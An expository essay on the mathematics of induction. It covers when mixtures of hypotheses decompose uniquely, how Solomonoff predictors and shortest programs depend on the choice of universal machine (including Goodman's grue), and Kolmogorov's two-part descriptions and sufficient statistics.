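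In 1948, Shizuo Kakutani proved a dichotomy for independent coin flips with biases that vary over time. If neither of two such processes rules out any finite sequence that the other allows, then they are either mutually singular or each absolutely continuous with respect to the other. When the biases stay away from 0 and 1, the processes are singular exactly if the squared differences between their biases add up to infinity. *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomy in Markov Measures* (2021) extends the dichotomy to many processes with memory.

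Suppose a fair coin has two rival hypotheses. At flip t, the first puts the chance of heads at 1/2 + 1/(4t), and the second at 1/2 + 1/(4√t). Both start at 0.75 and approach 0.5, so in the long run either would forecast the next flip well. The squared differences from 1/2 have a finite sum for the first rival, so its odds against the fair-coin hypothesis settle at a positive value. For the second the sum is infinite, so its odds approach zero, but after a million flips its likelihood ratio is typically still around one sixth.

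Hypotheses that make identical forecasts have a likelihood ratio of one after every observation, so the odds between them stay at their prior value. This happens to μ and σ in the simulated coin, and to the two programs for the squares. If Ada's machine makes the multiplying program ten bits shorter than the adding one, she will think it about a thousand times as likely, whether she has seen four terms or four billion.

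By the same reasoning, if the coin is biased, the odds of "fair" against "biased" go to zero for both Ada and Ben, and Ada becomes certain of "biased". But "die" gives two thirds of its probability to the biased coin, so the ratio of its likelihood to that of "biased" settles at 2/3. Ben's weights of 0.1 on "biased" and 0.6 on "die" become 0.1 and 0.4, or 20 and 80 per cent after rescaling, even though he and Ada agree on every forecast.

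### When the decomposition is unique

Some decompositions are unique once one restricts what may count as a hypothesis. The best known result of this kind is Bruno de Finetti's, about *exchangeable* sequences, in which the probability of a run of observations does not depend on their order. Ben's predictor is an example, since it gives heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads the same probability, 1/12. De Finetti showed that every infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails is a mixture of independent flips of a coin with a constant bias. In symbols, a run with h heads in n flips has probability

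$$P(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^h (1-\theta)^{n-h}\, d\lambda(\theta),$$

where λ is a distribution over the bias θ. *A nonstandard proof of de Finetti's theorem* (2019) stresses that λ is unique. One can see why from *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (2021), which identifies λ with the distribution of the long-run share of heads. The predictor already fixes that distribution. So anyone who makes Ben's forecasts, and who insists on hypotheses with a constant bias and independent flips, must weight the biases evenly. The urn and the fully specified sequences are still decompositions of the same predictor, but they don't meet this condition.

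De Finetti's theorem fails for finite sequences. Suppose we draw both balls without replacement from an urn containing one red and one black ball. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. But a mixture of independent draws can rule out two reds only by giving all its weight to a zero chance of red, and it would then always yield two blacks. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (2014) shows that a formula like de Finetti's still holds if weights may be negative. In the urn example, a weight of 2 on a chance of one half and −1/2 on each of "always red" and "always black" gives the right probabilities. These weights add up to one, but a negative weight cannot be a degree of belief. The weights also need not be unique.

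Order matters in most processes, so they aren't exchangeable. A weaker condition is that the process is *stationary*, meaning that any pattern has the same probability no matter when you start looking. Take a "sticky" coin that repeats its last result nine times in ten and a "restless" one that repeats it one time in ten, both with a fair first flip. Each gives heads half the time in the long run. A half-and-half mixture of the two is stationary but not exchangeable. The sticky coin gives heads-heads-tails-tails a probability of 0.04 and heads-tails-heads-tails 0.0005. The restless coin gives them 0.0045 and 0.36, so the mixture gives them 0.02 and 0.18.

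A stationary process is *ergodic* if it isn't a mixture of two different stationary processes. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones in exactly one way. The half-and-half mixture is made of the sticky coin and the restless coin, and you can tell which one is in use from the long-run share of repeats. The theorem doesn't apply to processes that aren't stationary, such as the coin whose first flip alone is biased, the squares, or anything else with a trend.

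Jackson and colleagues wanted a result that doesn't need stationarity. They impose two requirements on a decomposition, one to stop it from being too coarse and one to stop it from being too fine.

The hypotheses should *follow patterns*, meaning that for someone who knows which hypothesis is true, the results of early flips make almost no difference to forecasts about the distant future. (The published version, *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1999), calls such hypotheses "sufficient for prediction".) A coin with a known bias meets this condition. Ben's whole distribution, taken as a single hypothesis, does not, because a long run of heads raises the forecast of heads at every later date. Splitting Ben's coins into those with a bias below one half and those above doesn't help, since early flips within each group still carry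 information about later ones.

The decomposition should also be *learnable*, meaning that someone who starts with the overall distribution and watches the flips should eventually make nearly the same forecasts as someone who was told at the start which hypothesis is true. The decomposition into biases is learnable, but the one into fully specified sequences is not, because someone who was told the sequence would always know the next flip for certain, and Ben will never be able to predict it with certainty.

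Jackson and colleagues prove that a decomposition with both properties exists, and is unique up to an equivalence, if the process is *asymptotically mixing*. Roughly, this means that after enough observations the next few results are almost independent of the distant future, so only early events may have permanent effects. Any mixture of Markov chains, in which the next result depends only on the present state, meets this condition. The decomposition comes from asking what an observer would believe after learning every fact about the sequence that would stay the same if any finite number of its terms changed, such as the long-run share of heads.

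Mixing fails in the paper's example, where new coins keep arriving. Each coin has its own independently chosen bias and is flipped again and again, at longer and longer intervals. A hypothesis that follows patterns must then specify the biases of all the coins, because one flip of a coin is evidence about its flips in the distant future. But an observer can't learn all the biases in time. However long the observer watches, the past is of little use on a fixed share of the flips, and someone who knew the biases would forecast those flips better. The paper leaves open whether some processes that violate a weaker version of the mixing condition could still have a decomposition with both properties.

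The theorem's equivalence ignores anything that doesn't affect the distant future. For example, a fair coin can be described as a half-and-half mixture of two coins, whose first flips have a 2/3 and a 1/3 chance of heads and whose later flips are all fair. Both this description and the one with a single fair coin are learnable and follow patterns, so the theorem implies that they are equivalent. The equivalence is loose enough to also hold between the single fair coin and a decomposition whose hypotheses specify, for certain pairs of flips that become ever rarer, whether the two flips will match. That decomposition isn't learnable, since an observer never knows whether the next pair will match. A stricter measure of distance is conjectured to exclude it.

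A process can be learnable in this sense even if the observer never finds out which hypothesis is true. For example, an observer with two identical copies of the true hypothesis forecasts perfectly but never discovers which copy is right. An observer can also close in on the true hypothesis without forecasting any better. Suppose each infinite sequence of coin flips is a hypothesis and all are equally likely, as with a fair coin. Each flip rules out half the remaining sequences, and the probability closes in on the true one, in the sense that the surviving sequences agree with it on more and more flips. Yet the forecast for the next flip stays at 0.5.

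The two uniqueness theorems can also give different answers for one predictor. Consider a process that starts with heads or tails with equal probability and then alternates. Neither alternating sequence is stationary by itself, since dropping the first flip of one gives the other. So the ergodic decomposition contains a single hypothesis, that the process alternates from a random start. But under this hypothesis the first flip determines the millionth, so it doesn't follow a pattern, and the decomposition of Jackson and colleagues contains two hypotheses, one for each sequence. Which decomposition gives the real structure depends on whether the starting point counts as part of it, and we can't settle that from the forecasts.

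Learners can nonetheless come to agree about some of what their hypotheses refer to. If their opinions merge in the Blackwell–Dubins sense, their probabilities also converge for any variable that the whole sequence determines, such as the long-run share of heads or which of the sticky and restless coins is in use. A learner who believes in a coin of unknown bias and one who believes in the urn will always agree on the probability that the share of heads ends up below 0.6, but they will still disagree about whether that share was a property of anything before the first flip.

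## Shortest programs on different machines

A learner can pick a single explanation instead of averaging over hypotheses. The obvious choice is the winning program, the shortest program on the learner's machine that fits the data so far. Since program length depends on the machine, two learners with different machines may pick different programs.

The invariance theorem limits how much their machines can disagree about length. Let $K_U(s)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes machine $U$ print the string $s$, and $K_U(V)$ the length of the shortest translator that makes $U$ behave exactly like machine $V$. Then

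$$K_U(s) \le K_U(V) + K_V(s).$$

This holds because the translator followed by $V$'s shortest program for $s$ is a program that makes $U$ print $s$. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ exchanged, so the lengths of any string's shortest programs on the two machines differ by at most the length of the longer translator.

That translator can be very long. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million random bits, then rigs a second machine to print the string when its input is 0 and to run the ordinary machine on whatever follows a 1. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one using one extra bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million extra bits to imitate the rigged one. The string has a probability of more than one half on the rigged machine and about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on the ordinary one.

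The same trick can favour a chosen program. If we reserve the input 0 for that program, it becomes the shortest one for whatever it prints. So any program that fits the data is the shortest such program on some universal machine.

The theorem also doesn't require two machines to rank programs in the same order. Suppose that on Ada's machine the multiplying program for the squares takes 100 bits and the adding program 110, while on Ben's they take 120 and 105. The shortest description of the squares is then 100 bits long for Ada and 105 for Ben. These lengths differ by only 5 bits, but Ada's shortest program multiplies and Ben's adds. Ada's odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of multiplying, and Ben's are $2^{15}$, or 32,768 to 1, in favour of adding. Since both programs output the squares, seeing more terms won't change these odds.

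If one program is shorter than another by a large enough margin on one machine, it is also shorter on the other machine. Suppose the translators between two machines are 1,000 bits long in each direction. Moving to the other machine can then lengthen the shorter program by at most 1,000 bits and shorten the longer one by at most 1,000. A program that is shorter by more than 2,000 bits on one machine is therefore also shorter on the other.

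### Why the winner settles

Suppose the sequence is computable, so that some program prints all of it. Let $p$ be the shortest such program on Ada's machine, or the first in alphabetical order if there are several, and let $L$ be its length in bits. Fewer than $2^{L+1}$ programs are shorter than $p$, or equally long and earlier in the alphabet. None of them prints the whole sequence, so each eventually prints a wrong symbol or stops printing, and from then on it no longer fits the data. Once all of them have failed, $p$ remains the winner forever.

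The same argument applies to Ben's machine. Once both winners have settled, they print the same sequence, so Ada and Ben agree on every future term. But the argument doesn't require the two programs to work the same way, and with the lengths above, Ada will end up with a program that multiplies and Ben with one that adds.

Ada can't generally know whether her winner will change again. A short program may match the sequence for an enormous number of terms before it prints a wrong one. Another may have matched every term so far and still be running, and no general procedure can determine whether it will ever print the next one.

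Ada may also make many mistakes before she settles. If she forecasts with the winner alone, she may make one each time a winner fails, and the proof shows only that there are fewer than $2^{L+1}$ failures. A learner who averages over all the programs has a total penalty of only about $L$ bits.

### Green and grue

Two learners can make opposite forecasts from the same data before each has settled on a shortest program, as in Neth's example of ten zeros. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in 1955. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

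Whether "green" or "grue" seems more complicated depends on which colour words are basic. To us, "grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions observation. But people whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if observed and green if not, would have to define "green" as grue if observed and bleen if not. To them, "green" would be the complicated word.

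One can build a machine that works like their language. Its output represents a green emerald as 0 and a blue one as 1, and it is an ordinary universal machine except that it swaps the 0s and 1s in its output from the eleventh position onwards. It is still universal, since a program can undo the swap. On this machine, the short program "print 0 forever" prints ten zeros and then ones, while a program that prints endless zeros must specify the eleventh position. So after ten green emeralds, a learner with this machine will expect a blue one.

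An eleventh green emerald refutes the program favored on the modified machine. By the settling argument, a learner using this machine can make only finitely many such mistakes. But however many green emeralds we have seen, there is another universal machine whose swap comes at the next position. Neth concludes that, without a principled reason to prefer "natural" machines to "gruesome" ones, Solomonoff's framework gives us no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros.

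### When the data are random

If the observations are fair coin flips, the shortest program that prints them keeps changing as more flips are added. Each program prints at most one infinite sequence, and there are only countably many programs, so with probability one every program's output eventually differs from the flips. A program that prints $n$ fair flips typically needs about $n$ bits, most of which list the results.

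A learner who wants a single explanation for such data can choose a hypothesis by its two-part description, which first states the hypothesis and then picks out the data given that hypothesis. The total length is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{w_\nu} + \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x)},$$

where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu$. The hypothesis with the shortest total is also the one with the highest posterior probability. Suppose it takes 1 bit to state "fair" and 10 bits to state "biased" (heads three times in four). After 20 flips with 15 heads, the totals are 21 bits for "fair" and about 26 for "biased", so the learner selects "fair". After 100 flips with 75 heads they are 101 and about 91, and the learner switches to "biased".

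Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that the selected hypothesis's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one if the true distribution is on the list. So two learners with different machines will again come to agree on forecasts. But the guarantee is much weaker than for the full mixture. If the truth has prior weight $w$, the expected squared differences between forecast and truth add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ for the mixture and at most $21/w$ for the selected hypothesis. If the truth takes 10 bits to state, these bounds are about 7 for the mixture and about 21,500 for the selected hypothesis. If it takes 30 bits, they are about 21 and about 22.5 billion.

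The gap can occur, and one of their examples closely resembles grue. Suppose the true sequence is all ones. Each of 1,023 rival hypotheses predicts ones up to its own switching point and zeros after that, and all 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight. One way to forecast with two-part descriptions is to find the best hypothesis for each possible next symbol and compare the two. For the first 1,023 steps, some rival that predicts a zero next always scores as well as the truth, so the forecast stays at one half and the squared errors add up to about 512. The full mixture accounts for how many hypotheses predict each symbol, so it starts by giving a zero a probability of 1/1,024, and its squared errors add up to only about 1.3.

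Large total errors can also arise with ordinary coins. Poland and Hutter take a fair coin and a long list of equally weighted rival hypotheses, in which the chance of heads is 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. The total error grows in proportion to the number of rivals, but it is spread over a very large number of flips, and the error at flip $n$ shrinks roughly as $1/n$. They consider this tolerable in practice.

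The selected hypothesis need not be the true one, even in the long run. In another of their examples, the true sequence is all zeros, and the hypothesis that gives this sequence probability 1 has a weight of 1/8. If a rival has the remaining 7/8 and gives a one at step $t$ a probability of $2^{-t}$, then it gives endless zeros a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. Multiplied by 7/8, this is still about twice the weight of the truth. The learner will therefore select the rival forever, although its forecasts quickly approach the true ones. A learner with the two weights reversed will select the truth forever.

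Sometimes the learner never settles on one hypothesis. Poland and Hutter construct two hypotheses whose likelihood ratio keeps crossing its own limit. If the prior odds exactly offset this limit, the learner switches hypothesis at every step. This switching requires an exact balance, and it affects the forecasts less and less.

Andrew Barron had shown earlier that the learner eventually settles on the true hypothesis if the hypotheses are mutually singular, as coins with different fixed biases are. This result doesn't cover Solomonoff's list, which also includes, for example, a coin that is loaded only on its first flip. If the coin is actually fair but the loaded one has a much shorter description on Ben's machine, he may select the loaded-coin hypothesis forever.

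### Looking for a privileged machine

These disagreements would disappear if there were one right machine, or one right way to average over machines. Müller looked for such an average. He proposed giving a machine more weight the more easily other machines can imitate it, because unnatural machines, such as the one rigged to print a million random bits, seem hard to imitate.

To define the weights, he imagines a random walk among universal machines. After a machine reads one bit, it responds to the rest of its input as some machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If both bits lead to universal machines, a coin flip decides between them. If only one does, the walk follows that bit. A machine's weight would be the share of steps the walk spends there in the long run. The walk can get from the rigged machine to the ordinary one in a single step, but needs a very long and specific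 run of bits to get back.

Unfortunately, these long-run shares are all zero. Müller proves this with a chain of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$, in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits, then behaves like an ordinary machine if the bits are all zeros and like $M_{i+1}$ otherwise. A walk that starts at $M_1$ stays on the chain forever with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 per cent. So it may never return to its starting point, and no set of weights that adds up to one can describe where it spends its time. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates a slightly altered copy of itself.

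The method does work for some restricted sets of machines. In one of them, every machine resets to imitating a particular universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. If this string is 3 bits long, the machine that results from the reset gets at least an eighth of the total weight. But someone had to choose both the string and the machine to imitate, so the result still depends on an arbitrary choice.

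Müller also gives a more general argument, based on renaming. If the method works for a set of machines, it works equally well after the same computable relabelling is applied to all their outputs, but each string's probability moves to its new label. The swap of zeros and ones after the tenth position is one such relabelling. He describes a physicist who wants to measure the complexity of a gas's state, and who could encode it by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round. He argues that every attempt to remove the dependence on machines must fail because it faces this ambiguity.

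The argument seems right for any criterion that treats all computable encodings alike. One might still prefer certain encodings, for example because our instruments deliver data in that form, but the reasons would have to come from outside the theory of computation.

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) considers a learner that spreads prior weights over all universal machines and averages their predictors. He proves that the average is always the Solomonoff predictor of some single machine, and that every Solomonoff predictor is such an average.

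In one direction, each machine's predictor is already a mixture of all the hypotheses, so averaging these predictors gives another mixture of the same kind. The other direction works like the earlier proof that every Solomonoff predictor is a mixture over one fixed list. A small part of the weight is spread over all the machines, and the rest goes to a single machine, chosen so that the average equals the target predictor. So weights over all the machines can still strongly favor one, and choosing the weights is as arbitrary as choosing a machine.

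In 2009, Hutter posed identifying "natural" Turing machines as an open problem. Young regards his own result as a partial answer, because it shows that if some machines are especially suited to induction, arbitrary weights over all universal machines can't capture this. In Young's scheme, a learner who has seen many separate sequences from one source still comes to give more weight to the machines that gave those sequences high probability, but the weights of two machines with the same predictor always change by the same factor.

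The usual defence of Solomonoff's predictors is that each of them learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg points out that this applies to all of them equally, so an argument for one machine needs other grounds. He suspects that such an argument will amount to an argument for a particular inductive bias, an assumption about what the data will be like. The emerald example seems to support him. We presumably prefer the ordinary machine to the one that swaps its symbols at the eleventh position because, in our experience, things rarely change colour on an arbitrary date, which is a good reason but also a belief about the world.

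### When two programs are the same algorithm

Even if one predictor were privileged, that wouldn't determine which program for the squares is the simplest. If we swap the routines that Ada's machine runs for the 100-bit and 110-bit programs, both programs still print the squares. Every input therefore produces the same output as before, and the predictor is unchanged, but the 100-bit program now adds. Müller defines a computer as a function from inputs to outputs, so by his definition Ada's machine is the same computer before and after the swap.

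To say that the machines' shortest programs differ, we need a standard for when two programs are the same algorithm. Requiring only the same output is too loose, since multiplication and repeated addition would then be the same algorithm, while requiring the same text is too strict, since renaming a variable would produce a new one. The right standard is somewhere in between, but it is hard to say where.

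Ben's machine has no instruction for multiplication, so it computes 5 × 5 as 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5. We can turn this program into the adding one through a series of small changes:

1. The program computes each square from scratch, by adding n to itself until it has n copies.
2. It keeps the previous square and adds n − 1 and then n, so that 25 is 16 + 4 + 5.
3. It adds these two numbers together beforehand, so that 25 is 16 + 9.
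4. It stores the odd number 9 and raises it by 2 each time, so it no longer has to work it out from n.

At least one of the changes must produce a new algorithm, because otherwise the first and last programs would be the same algorithm, and there would be no difference between Ada and Ben. Yet each change looks like tidying that leaves the algorithm the same, and optimising compilers make similar changes automatically to save multiplications.

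If we compare running times instead, which program is faster depends on the machine and the task. On Ada's machine, her program finds the thousandth square far faster than Ben's. On Ben's machine, where multiplying means adding repeatedly, hers takes about 1,000 additions and his takes about 2,000. But to find all of the first thousand squares on Ben's machine, his program still takes about 2,000 additions, while hers takes about 500,000.

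A more promising test is to change what is stored in memory, as when somebody moved the falling body. Changing the stored square separates the program in step 1, which starts afresh and so is unaffected, from the other three, which carry the change forward. Changing a stored odd number would instead separate the program in step 4 from the rest, because only it stores one. The test gives definite answers, but only after we have decided which variables to change.

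By this test, translation can preserve an algorithm. If Ben's machine simulates Ada's step by step, it keeps a copy of her machine's memory, and interfering with the copy has the same effect as interfering with the original. So Ben can represent Ada's explanation, but his machine makes it less probable than his own explanation.

Young suggests that practical learners might recognise and combine programs that make identical predictions. No general procedure can find all such pairs, although simple algebra is enough for the squares. A learner who only watches the sequence would lose nothing by combining the multiplying and adding programs. But if someone might change the stored total, the learner should keep the programs separate, because the next term after a change can show which is wrong.

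## Two-part descriptions: separating structure from noise

The shortest program that outputs the results of 1,000 flips of a biased coin contains two kinds of information. A small part describes the coin's bias, and the rest specifies the particular sequence of flips. In the early 1970s the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the two that depends only on the data and on the lengths of programs. He described the structure by specifying a finite set of strings that contains the data, and the noise by giving the data's position in a list of that set.

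Let $K(S)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints every member of a set $S$ and then stops. A position in a list of $|S|$ members takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits, so for any set $S$ that contains the string $x$,

$$K(x) \le K(S) + \log_2 |S| + \text{a constant},$$

where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $x$. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, call $S$ a *sufficient statistic* for $x$ if the two sides are about equal, so that describing $x$ in two parts wastes nothing. A string can have many sufficient statistics. The one with the smallest $K(S)$ is the *minimal sufficient statistic*, and in Kolmogorov's proposal it contains all the structure in $x$ and nothing else.

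### A string with 300 ones

Suppose $x$ has 1,000 bits, of which 300 are ones, and is otherwise random. The number of ones is between 0 and 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits. About $2^{876}$ strings of this length have exactly 300 ones, so specifying which of them is $x$ takes another 876 bits. "Otherwise random" means that no program for $x$ is much shorter than the total of 886 bits. Five sets that contain $x$ compare as follows, if we take the length of the string as known and ignore a few bits of overhead.

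| Set | Bits to state the set | Bits to give the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with 300 ones | 10 | 876 | 886 |
| Whichever half of that list contains $x$ | 11 | 875 | 886 |
| Only $x$ | 886 | 0 | 886 |
| Strings with 300 ones, except one unrelated random string | 886 | 876 | 1,762 |

The set of all strings does not capture the shortage of ones, and its total is 114 bits too long. The set that holds only $x$ has the right total, but using it means treating every random detail of the run as structure. The simplest set that reaches 886 bits is the set of strings with 300 ones. This agrees with ordinary statistics, where the number of ones is a sufficient statistic for a coin's bias.

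The last row adapts an example from Vereshchagin and Shen's *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). Removing one string from the set leaves $x$ as typical a member as before, but the description of the set must now include the missing string, which has nothing to do with $x$. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that if $x$ is a typical member of a set but the total is too long, there is a simpler set in which $x$ is about as typical and the total is about right. So a learner can look for a short total, which is easier to check than typicality.

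"About" here means within a few multiples of the logarithm of the string's length, as in most of this theory. For a 1,000-bit string that logarithm is roughly 10 bits, which is as many as it takes to state the number of ones. The theorems this example illustrates are informative only for much longer strings.

### The trade-off curve

Kolmogorov's *structure function* records how small a set one can get for a given budget of bits:

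$$h_x(i) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le i\}.$$

For the string with 300 ones, the function starts at 1,000 and drops to 876 when the budget reaches 10 bits. Each further bit halves the set, so the function falls by one per bit until it reaches 0 at a budget of 886 bits. The minimal sufficient statistic is the set found at the smallest budget for which the budget plus $h_x$ falls to $K(x)$. This budget, here 10 bits, is the string's *sophistication*, a measure of how much structure it has.

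Other strings have very different curves. The curve must fall by at least one for each extra bit allowed for describing the set, and it must reach zero at $K(x)$. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that within such limits every shape belongs to some string. At one extreme are *antistochastic* strings. One of these might have 1,000 bits and a shortest program of 500, so it isn't random. But sets that take noticeably fewer than 500 bits to state capture none of its regularity, since none of them gives a total much below 1,000. The simplest sufficient statistic is therefore about as complicated as the string itself.

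### Changing the machine

Suppose the translators between Ada's and Ben's machines are at most $t$ bits long. The list of a set's members is a string, so by the invariance theorem $K(S)$ changes by at most $t$ from one machine to the other, and the number of members doesn't change. Ben's curve at a budget of $i + t$ therefore lies no higher than Ada's at $i$, and vice versa. If $t$ is 1,000, their curves are practically the same for a string of a billion bits, but may have little in common for a string of 1,000 bits.

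Sophistication is less stable, because it depends on how close a two-part total must come to the minimum. In *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) define it for a tolerance $c$ as the length of the simplest model whose two-part total exceeds the length of the shortest program by at most $c$ bits. They prove that for infinitely many strings, raising the tolerance from $c$ to $c$ plus a fixed multiple of $\log c$ lowers sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. Changing the machine is much like changing the tolerance, since a set within $c$ bits of the minimum for Ada is only guaranteed to be within $c + 2t$ bits for Ben. Ada and Ben could therefore disagree greatly about how much structure a string has, even though their curves nearly agree.

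They may also select different sets. Suppose stating the set of strings with 300 ones takes 150 bits on Ben's machine. The total is then 1,026 bits, more than the 1,000 for the set of all strings, so Ben treats the shortage of ones as noise. With 10,000 bits and 3,000 ones, the smaller set shortens the position by about 1,190 bits, so he selects it, as Ada does.

Longer data don't always help, because very different sets can reach the same point on the curve at any length. Suppose a recording consists of a 500-bit tune followed by 500 bits of hiss, neither of which has a shorter description. The set of all 1,000-bit strings that begin with this tune takes 500 bits to describe, and picking out the recording within that set takes another 500. The same is true of the set of all 1,000-bit strings that end with this hiss. Both sets are sufficient statistics, but they contain independent information.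 As hypotheses, they also lead to opposite forecasts, since a learner who assumed the tune would predict the first half with certainty and guess at the rest, while a learner who assumed the hiss would do the reverse. The whole recording is incompressible, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which is the simplest set with the right total. Under that description, the tune counts as noise along with the hiss.

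No theorem seems to directly compare the sets that learners select on different machines, but a result that Vereshchagin and Shen give for a single machine offers a partial answer. If $A$ and $B$ are sufficient statistics for $x$, and $A$ is minimal by a clear margin, then a short program can compute $A$ from $B$. A clear margin here means that every noticeably simpler set gives a much longer total description.

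Let $A$ be Ada's choice and $B$ be Ben's. Ben's set $B$ is also a sufficient statistic on Ada's machine if she allows $2t$ more bits of tolerance. So if $A$ is minimal by a margin that covers those extra bits, a short program can compute $A$ from $B$. If $B$ has a similar margin on Ben's machine, a short program can also compute $B$ from $A$. The two sets then contain the same information, even if they have different members. The argument fails without such a margin, as it does when Ben's 150 bits exceed the 114 bits to be saved.

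### Information about which programs halt

However, the information that the two sets share may have little to do with the data. It may concern the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. No general procedure can solve this problem, but a single number of about $j$ bits is enough to solve it for all programs of at most $j$ bits. Bédard (2020) explains in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* that if we know how many of these programs halt, we can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will.

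Vereshchagin and Shen, developing work by Gács and colleagues, use a closely related number to build models. They list all strings that have a program of at most $m$ bits, in the order in which a search through the programs finds them. If there are 13 such strings, they cut the list into blocks of eight, four and one, since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1. If $x$ comes tenth, it is in the block of four. The first two binary digits of 13, which is 1101, are enough to find that block, because they stand for the block of eight and the block of four. Giving the position of $x$ within its block takes two more bits, the same as the number of digits left out.

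A block of $2^j$ strings takes about $m - j$ bits to describe, and a position in it takes $j$ bits. If $m$ is $K(x)$, the total is about $K(x)$, so the block is a sufficient statistic for $x$. This construction works for any string and uses nothing about the string except when the search finds it.

Vereshchagin and Shen prove that for every set containing $x$, some block of this kind does about as well or better, and a short program can compute the block from the set. If the set is already minimal by a clear margin, the block can't be much simpler than the set, so a short program can also compute the set from the block. They also prove that all blocks that take $i$ bits to state contain essentially the same information, which is which programs of up to about $i$ bits halt.

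If two strings have minimal sufficient statistics of equal length, each with a clear margin, the two statistics contain the same information. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine someone who hopes to restore old, scratched recordings by keeping the structure and discarding the noise. Two different recordings might yield the same result, which would contain information about computability theory rather than about the recordings.

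Bauwens (2018), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models and initial segments...*, uses running times to connect sufficient statistics to halting information. He defines the depth of a string as, roughly, the number of bits of halting information needed to know how long to search for one of its shortest programs. A program for a sufficient statistic, which is a set containing the string, is nearly a shortest program for the string when combined with the string's position in the set. Its running time is therefore a long enough limit for the search. By that time, every program shorter than the depth that will ever halt has done so, and anyone who has the set can work out which of those programs halt.

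He also proves that the minimal sufficient statistic can contain information other than halting information. For infinitely many strings, it is longer than the string's depth by a fixed fraction of the string's length, although the string contains no more halting information than its depth. He calls the surplus noise. It appears when the total length of the two-part description must match the shortest program's length to within a constant. If the tolerance instead grows extremely slowly with the string's length, the simplest set is again equivalent to halting information alone.

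Learners with different machines share most of this information about which programs halt. Suppose Ada knows which of her programs of up to 5,000 bits halt, and a 1,000-bit translator lets her machine run Ben's programs. Putting the translator in front of any of Ben's programs of up to 4,000 bits gives a program of at most 5,000 bits for her machine, which halts exactly when Ben's does. She therefore also knows which of those programs of Ben's halt. Ben can work out the same about her programs. Their minimal sets can therefore overlap heavily even if they have studied unrelated recordings.

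This trouble should seldom arise with ordinary data. The set of strings with 300 ones takes only 10 bits to describe, too few for the equivalence to mean anything. Vereshchagin and Shen also show that minimal sets with longer descriptions are rare. If a random process has a short program, the probability that it produces an $n$-bit string with no nearly sufficient set describable in at most $\alpha$ bits is at most $2^{-\alpha}$ times some power of $n$. When $\alpha$ is a few hundred or more, that probability is negligible at any realistic length. But the same theorem implies that the method will almost never find an elaborate structure in ordinary data. It finds something simple, such as a count of ones, and assigns the rest to noise, as it did with the tune.

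### Strong models

Vereshchagin and Shen's survey describes a repair that restricts how the model may be computed from the data. A set $S$ is a *strong* model for $x$ if a short program that halts on *every* input computes $S$ from $x$. The set of strings with 300 ones is a strong model for each of its members, because a short program can count the ones in any string and list all the strings with the same count. The obvious program for computing a block from $x$ waits until $x$ appears on the list, so it never halts when given a string that has no short program.

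An equivalent and more intuitive definition is that strong models are, up to small changes, the sets produced by sorting strings into non-overlapping classes in a simple way. For example, one can sort strings by how many ones they have or by their first 500 bits. The blocks, however, sort only the strings that have short programs, and no procedure can recognise in general which strings those are.

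The restriction excludes the blocks in at least some cases. Vereshchagin and Shen take an antistochastic string $y$ of length $2k$ whose shortest program has about $k$ bits, and append $2k$ random bits. The set of all strings of length $4k$ that begin with $y$ is then a strong model and a minimal sufficient statistic. Some of the blocks may reach about the same point on the curve, but for large $k$ none of those is strong. In this example the method identifies $y$ as the structure and the appended bits as noise, as one would expect.

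Strong models also give a better uniqueness result. If a strong model is minimal by a clear margin, a short program that halts on every input can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. Two such models can therefore be computed from each other in this way, and a simple reversible relabelling turns one into the other. The argument about Ada and Ben carries over, since a program that halts on every input still does so when a translator runs it on another machine. Their strong minimal sets would agree up to a relabelling if the margins are again large enough to cover the translators.

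However, some strings have no good strong models. For example, a "strange" string might have 3,000 bits and a shortest program of 2,000. It belongs to a set of $2^{1000}$ strings that takes 1,000 bits to state, so the set is a sufficient statistic. But every strong model that takes noticeably fewer than 2,000 bits to state has a total of about 3,000, which is no better than writing the string out. This holds even if "short" programs may have up to 1,000 bits. The simplest strong sufficient statistic is about as complicated as the string itself. By the bound on random processes, such strings should almost never arise by chance.

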